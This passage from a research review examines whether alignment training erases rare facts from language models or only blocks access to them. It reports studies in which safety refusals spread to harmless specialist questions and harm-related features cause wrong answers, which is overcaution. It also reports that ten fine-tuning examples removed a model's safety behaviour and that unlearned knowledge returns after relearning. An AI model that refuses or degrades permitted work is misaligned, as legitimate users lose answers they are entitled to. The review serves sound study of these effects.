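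The experiment is weak evidence that preference training makes models abstain. Yang and colleagues did not count the "I don't know" replies, and standard DPO lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. The questions also tested common knowledge, but the same failures would lower scores on rare facts too.

### Safety refusals and specialist questions

Badhe and colleagues argue that models extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions. Refusing a harmful request and admitting ignorance have different purposes, but they may share part of a mechanism. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unknowable, one request for something harmful or private, and a minimally edited version of each that a model should answer.

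For both safety refusals and knowledge refusals, Son and colleagues subtracted the model's internal state on an answerable prompt from its state on the matching refused one. The two directions were similar, with peak cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also identified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals identified only 58–63% of the safety cases correctly. The study kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the results may differ for borderline questions.

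The overlap suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it quicker to say "I don't know". Consistent with this, Son and colleagues found that general ability and correct answers to knowledge questions fell substantially when they trained models to refuse harmful requests first and to admit ignorance second. The reverse order preserved both. They suggest that safety training can suppress answering in general when knowledge-refusal training follows it. A poor training order could therefore reduce correct answers even if the model still had the facts.

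Safety training can also produce wrong answers without an explicit refusal. In another study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers added a harmful purpose to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered with 100% accuracy, and its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to an interaction between harm-detection and refusal features that reduced attention to the correct answer. The model had the knowledge, since it answered every question correctly without the added purpose.

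The drop shows how legitimate specialists might get worse answers, but it does not measure that loss, because those questions had a harmful purpose. A toxicologist who asks for the lethal dose of an obscure plant poison wants a rare fact, but the question could resemble a harmful request. If its wording activates the same features, the model may give a wrong dose even though it would have given the right one in another context, and a test would count the fact as forgotten.

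Researchers could adapt Son and colleagues' matched prompts to measure how much safety training reduces a model's ability to provide rare facts. They would ask for the same rare fact in a sensitive professional context and in a neutral one, before and after safety training. A loss only in the sensitive context would suggest refusal behaviour. They would also need to test equally rare facts from a harmless field, such as the birthplaces of mathematicians, to separate the effect of safety training from any general loss of rare knowledge.

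### Scoring abstentions without calling them forgetting

Jackson and colleagues' four categories are a good starting point, but their net score is unsuitable for measuring forgetting. Suppose a base model answers 30 of 100 rare questions correctly and the rest wrongly, for a net score of −40. The aligned model answers 20 correctly and declines the other 80, for a net score of +20. The net score rises by 60 points even though correct answers fall by a third. Accuracy on attempted questions has the same problem, since it rises from 30% to 100%. A model that declined every question would have scored zero on Jackson and colleagues' original test and ranked fourth of the 36 models.

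A better method is the question-by-question comparison that Harmon and colleagues used, with abstentions counted separately from wrong answers. In this invented example, the base model knew 200 rare facts:

| Aligned model's reply | Number of facts |
|---|---|
| Correct | 120 |
| No answer | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 |

The model has lost 40% of the facts if every abstention counts as forgetting, and 15% if none does. A study should report both figures for each popularity group, because the gap between them is likely to be wider for rare facts.

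Researchers can narrow the range by asking the 50 unanswered questions again with a prompt that requires a best guess. If the model gets 35 right, the loss is 45 facts, or 22.5%. The base model should get the same prompt, with several samples per question, so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge in only one model. Researchers should also run the main test with and without permission to abstain, because trained caution can disappear when the prompt no longer gives that permission.

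A hedged reply that contains the right answer, such as "Probably Samara, but I'm not certain", should count as correct, with the hedge recorded separately. A reply too vague to answer the question, such as "She was a mathematician, possibly born in Europe", should count as unanswered. In longer replies, researchers should count correct and wrong facts separately, as Lin, Gao and colleagues did, because a longer biography can contain more of both.

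Some models still reply "I don't know" when the prompt demands a guess. Those replies belong in a separate category because they don't show whether the model lost the fact or learned not to answer.

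## Recall probes: are the missing facts erased or out of reach?

When a model gives the wrong birthplace for Lehmer or refuses to guess, repeating the question reveals little. Researchers look for the fact in other ways, and the table lists six, from weakest to strongest. A stronger probe gives the model more help or examines its weights more directly, so a failure is better evidence that the fact is gone. A success can be harder to interpret, because the help may have supplied the answer.

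| Probe | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | The original wording was an obstacle | Very little, because the new wording may be just as hard |
| Give the model the original text and let it continue | The weights hold the fact, unless the passage gives the answer away | The fact is missing, or the model learned it from some other text |
| Sample many answers | The right answer still has some probability, though it may be a guess | Its probability is too low for that many samples to reveal |
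| Offer multiple-choice options | The model recognises the answer or can rule out the others | Little of the fact remains, if the model followed the format |
| Read the internal activations | The model's internal state separates right answers from wrong ones | This classifier found no trace, but another might |
| Retrain briefly and time the recovery | Something survived that makes the fact easier to restore | The fact has probably gone, or the retraining took the wrong form |

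Researchers should run the same probe on the base model, since a fact that was already out of reach before alignment was not lost during it. They should also run it on facts the model never learned, to measure how often the probe falsely detects knowledge.

### Asking again in other ways

Better prompts can recover most of the facts a model seems to have lost. *Knowing but Not Saying* collected 300 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning on medical questions and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the tuned model's reply was too long or in the wrong format. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90.0% of the answers, which leaves about 30 facts that the model might have lost.

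The same fine-tuning cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects than TriviaQA, from 19.3% to 11.6%. This is a relative loss of 40%, compared with 32% on TriviaQA. Two instruction-tuned Qwen models instead lost a larger share of their score on TriviaQA. None of the 300 failures were PopQA questions, so the recovery rate for obscure subjects could be lower.

Having the model complete the original text comes closer to how it learned the fact. This probe showed that invented biographies survived refusal training. Models that replied "I don't know" to questions could still finish the sentences.

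Sampling can find answers that have become unlikely. If the right answer has a 0.5% chance on each attempt, 1,000 samples will almost certainly include it. If the chance is 0.05%, they will miss it about 61% of the time. Khalil and Mourad's test of Gemma and Mistral used only 8 to 12 samples, so a missing answer there is weak evidence of erasure. A correct answer can also be luck, since a model that retains only the fact that Lehmer was born in Russia may name dozens of Russian cities in 1,000 attempts, including Samara.

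Multiple choice has a similar weakness. If the other options are Paris, Lima and Cairo, the same model will pick Samara without knowing the fact. But with well-chosen options, multiple choice can separate recognition from recall. On a matched set of TriviaQA facts, *Knowing but Not Saying* reports that the score for written answers fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after fine-tuning, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the correct answer also remained the model's top choice nearly as often as before, which fits the finding that most failures were in format.

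A model can appear to have lost a fact it still stores when a question is harder. Maharjan and Liu asked multiple-choice questions about little-known entertainers, identifying them first by name and then only by description. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from about 78% to 57% when the questions left out the name.

### WikiProfile and the popularity gap

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, combined several of these probes in a test called WikiProfile. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each fact has ten questions:

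- Two give the model the article's text up to the fact, then ask it to finish the sentence or answer a question.
- Four ask about the fact without the text, in two wordings and two directions (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at the Boardwalk).
- Four are multiple-choice versions.

The researchers collected eight answers to each question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct. By their definition, a model encodes a fact if it passes either of the two questions that include the article's text, and it knows the fact only if it passes all four questions asked without that text.

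Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The researchers took common facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and rare facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
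|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled directly, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Gain from thinking before answering | 11.3 points | 20.1 points | |
| Recalled with thinking, among encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

These figures imply that, of every 100 rare facts, the model recalled about 60 directly, stored another 35 that it could not recall directly, and lacked the remaining five or six. So about six in seven of the facts it failed to recall directly were still in its weights. This is the best evidence that the rare facts missing from a frontier model's answers are mostly out of reach rather than erased.

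Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models that had all gone through alignment and no base models, so the popularity gap they found is not evidence that alignment put rare facts out of reach. The gap could date from pretraining, and alignment could have widened it, narrowed it or left it unchanged. Their paper also cites work suggesting that training after pretraining teaches models to make better use of the knowledge they have stored.

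The direction of a question mattered more than its wording. Across 104 statistical tests, the researchers found no significant difference between questions that echoed the article's wording and questions in natural language. But GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74.0% when it ran in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the model had stored the connection but had trouble recalling it when asked in reverse.

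Smaller models store fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Most of the fine-tuning experiments on facts used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so when one of them can't recall a rare fact, it is more likely than a larger model to have never stored it.

The test also leaves out the rarest facts. Every fact comes from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose pretraining text. The test could include a fact from Lehmer's encyclopaedia entry, but not one that appears only on a local chess club's website. The source passages, which have a median length of about 100 words, may also help a model infer an answer it never memorised, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess.

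### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Reading a model's internal activations can reveal knowledge that its replies don't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, began with a definition. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and gave each one a score. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

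K depends on where the scores come from. The researchers computed external scores from the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. For internal scores, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to judge whether an answer was correct. They said a model had hidden knowledge when the internal scores gave a higher K than any of the external scores did.

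One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the six candidate answers were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, for a K of 0.375. The classifier did so in all eight.

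The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters. On average, K was 40% higher with the classifier than with the best external score, but the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. Sampling alone would have made those facts look lost.

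Later work casts doubt on how hidden this knowledge is. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked models to verify answers and compared a trained classifier with the model's own preference between "yes" and "no". That preference alone ranked valid answers above invalid ones with scores of 0.887 to 0.980, where 1 is perfect. The classifier raised the score by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in one with eight billion. The paper traces most failures to a bias towards one of the two replies. It also finds that ten surface features of an answer could match or beat a classifier on new data in the usual question-answering set-up, so some reported hidden knowledge may be an artefact.

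Even if the critique is right, the models hold more facts than they state, because a fact that shows up when a model checks an answer is still in its weights. The critique does make activation probes less necessary, since prompting the model to verify an answer may reveal nearly as much. Gekhman and colleagues did not sort their questions by popularity or test base models, so the gap they found can't show whether alignment hides rare facts in particular.

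### Thinking as a way to recover facts

Thinking before answering is the most practical way to reach a stored fact because it doesn't require access to the model's weights. When the thinking-optimised models that Calderon and colleagues tested couldn't recall a fact directly, thinking recovered it 40–65% of the time if it was encoded and at most 20% of the time if it wasn't. This suggests that thinking mainly retrieves stored facts, though some of the gain could come from inference.

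In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no logic. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so they could compare the two modes with the same weights, and drew up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions from SimpleQA and EntityQuestions. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both tests. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA, it nearly doubled the share in some comparisons.

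Two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash separated the possible causes:

1. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated until it was equally long. Accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Extra text apparently gives the model room for more computation, although very long filler stopped helping.
2. They extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This helped more than meaningless filler of similar length. For example, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but got the answer right when it had the related facts from its own reasoning, which had listed the kings in order.

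False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact stated in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of that difference, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

The risk could be greater for obscure subjects, because a model that has learned little about Lehmer has few true facts to prompt itself with and may generate false ones. In WikiProfile, however, the benefits outweighed that risk, since thinking helped most with the rare facts.

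By default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them with and without an instruction to think step by step, and reports that reinforcement learning can teach them to search their memory better. In *Beyond Reasoning*, reinforcement learning also improved direct recall, where models answer factual questions without intermediate steps. Thinking can conceal a loss in direct recall, which complicates comparisons between base and aligned models.

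### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Repeating a probe throughout training can show when a model loses access to a fact and when the fact itself begins to decay. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new ones. In the first 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

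To test whether the facts were erased, the researchers copied the model at many points in training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Retraining could restore the question format but not supply the tested answers. It brought accuracy back to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in copies from the end of the final stage. Almost all of the collapse was therefore a loss of access, though the 4% not recovered may have been erased.

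Zheng and colleagues found the same fragility in safety training. Ten fine-tuning examples that changed the assistant's identity cut Llama 2 7B Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten refusal examples restored it to about 99%. General habits, such as refusing or answering in a certain format, seem easy to switch off and on.

Real instruction tuning can cause both reversible and lasting losses. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), Zhang, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models for ten passes on the instruction sets Alpaca and Vicuna. At each stage, they tried to return the model to its base state by training it on web text with as many tokens as one pass of the instruction data. After early passes, the restored models matched or beat the base model on MMLU and ARC, a test of science and commonsense questions. After later passes, they scored below it, even though they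 again predicted ordinary web text as well as the base model did.

The differences on MMLU were only a few percentage points, and neither test separates rare facts from common ones. The restoring text may also have favoured common knowledge, because Zhang and colleagues chose passages that the model already found easy to predict. Such passages are more likely to mention well-known people such as Obama than lesser-known ones such as Lehmer, so the text would have been less likely to restore rare facts.

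*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, from November 2026, explains why suppression and erosion happen at different speeds. Its main experiment pretrained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped producing the other rules, but could still interpret them in a prompt. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

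The explanation depends on how far the weights move. A steady push in one direction moves them a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. Random noise partly cancels itself out, so it moves them only in proportion to η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore

$$t_{\text{push}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

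Across learning rates, suppression followed the first formula and the decay of the internal representations followed the second. At a third of the learning rate, suppression should therefore take three times as long to appear, and the decay nine times as long. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the decay, while weight decay towards zero made it happen sooner.

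A model pretrained on English and French behaved similarly when fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French within about 100 steps, and its internal representation of French sentences deteriorated later. Before that deterioration, retraining on French restored the language immediately, but afterwards the model relearned it much more slowly. This is the clearest use of relearning speed to distinguish suppression from loss.

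*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, from October 2026, applied the distinction to real facts. As OLMo 2 1B learned new facts, the experiment tracked 422 that the model could already recall. Recall of these old facts collapsed, then recovered when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers.

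The researchers attribute the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. When new answers have something in common, they push every internal representation in the same direction, and the new answers outrank the old ones. Removing the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix largely restored recall of the old facts, whichever kind of new fact the model had been trained on. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The researchers attribute the slower decline that remained to changes specific to each fact. Training on the real products had put the old facts out of reach but had not erased most of them.

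Deliberate deletion also often blocks access to many facts in the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training an unlearned model on questions about different entities in the same format brought back the forgotten answers, while training on text about the same entities in a different format did not. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that how accessible the deleted knowledge remained could predict how much of it would return after relearning, but not which facts would return. If retraining restores access to many facts at once, rare facts might return along with common ones, but neither study shows that they would.

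None of these recovery experiments varied how well known the old facts were. The invented biographies in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were all well learned, and the November study's grammar contained no facts. The OLMo experiment kept only facts the model already recalled correctly and did not group them by popularity.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did check popularity in their smaller experiment on gene-term codes, but they did not test whether lost codes could be recovered. The model lost 24 of the 43 codes it had known. Neither a term's popularity nor traces of prior knowledge significantly predicted which codes it lost, though the sample was small.

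### Which rare facts could come back

Rare facts that an aligned model withholds, or gives in the wrong format, are the easiest to recover, and a prompt with worked examples may be enough. Facts hidden by a shift common to many answers should also be recoverable, either by briefly retraining the model on other facts in the same format or, if the weights are available, by removing the shared part of the update. Letting the model think before it answers can retrieve some facts that a direct question does not, and it helps most with rare facts.

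Erosion specific to each fact is harder to reverse, because no single correction would undo thousands of small, different changes. It should also affect rare facts sooner if their margins are thinner. Nobody has measured this directly. The closest evidence comes from *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), which edited a model by removing parts of its weights that have little effect on its average prediction error. Common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed less than rarer ones. The ranking of relations only approximates their frequency, and a relation can be common while many of the facts within it are obscure. But the result suggests that some rare knowledge depends on parts of the weights that a model can lose with little increase in its average error.

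Limited capacity could also make losses permanent. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found that models pretrained close to saturation could not absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. When models had spare capacity, training them on text they had generated nearly eliminated forgetting. That remedy, like the random pretraining text used in InstructGPT's training, would probably protect common facts such as Obama's birthplace better than rare ones such as Lehmer's.

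Ordinary text is not a reliable safeguard either. *Knowing but Not Saying* reports that when 10,000 Wikipedia-style passages were mixed into the medical fine-tuning, Llama's PopQA score fell to 3.4%, compared with 11.6% without them. Training the model to match the base model's probabilities on the same passages kept the score at 15.2%. Exact-match scoring makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from knowledge and how much from format, but the text alone clearly didn't preserve the model's answers about obscure subjects.

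Alignment training usually uses little data and low learning rates, which is enough to suppress recall of facts but may not be enough to erode the facts themselves. Most rare facts that a model stops recalling after a short run are therefore probably still in its weights. The most likely exceptions are facts whose right answer was only slightly more probable than a wrong one, especially when the model goes through many rounds of further training.
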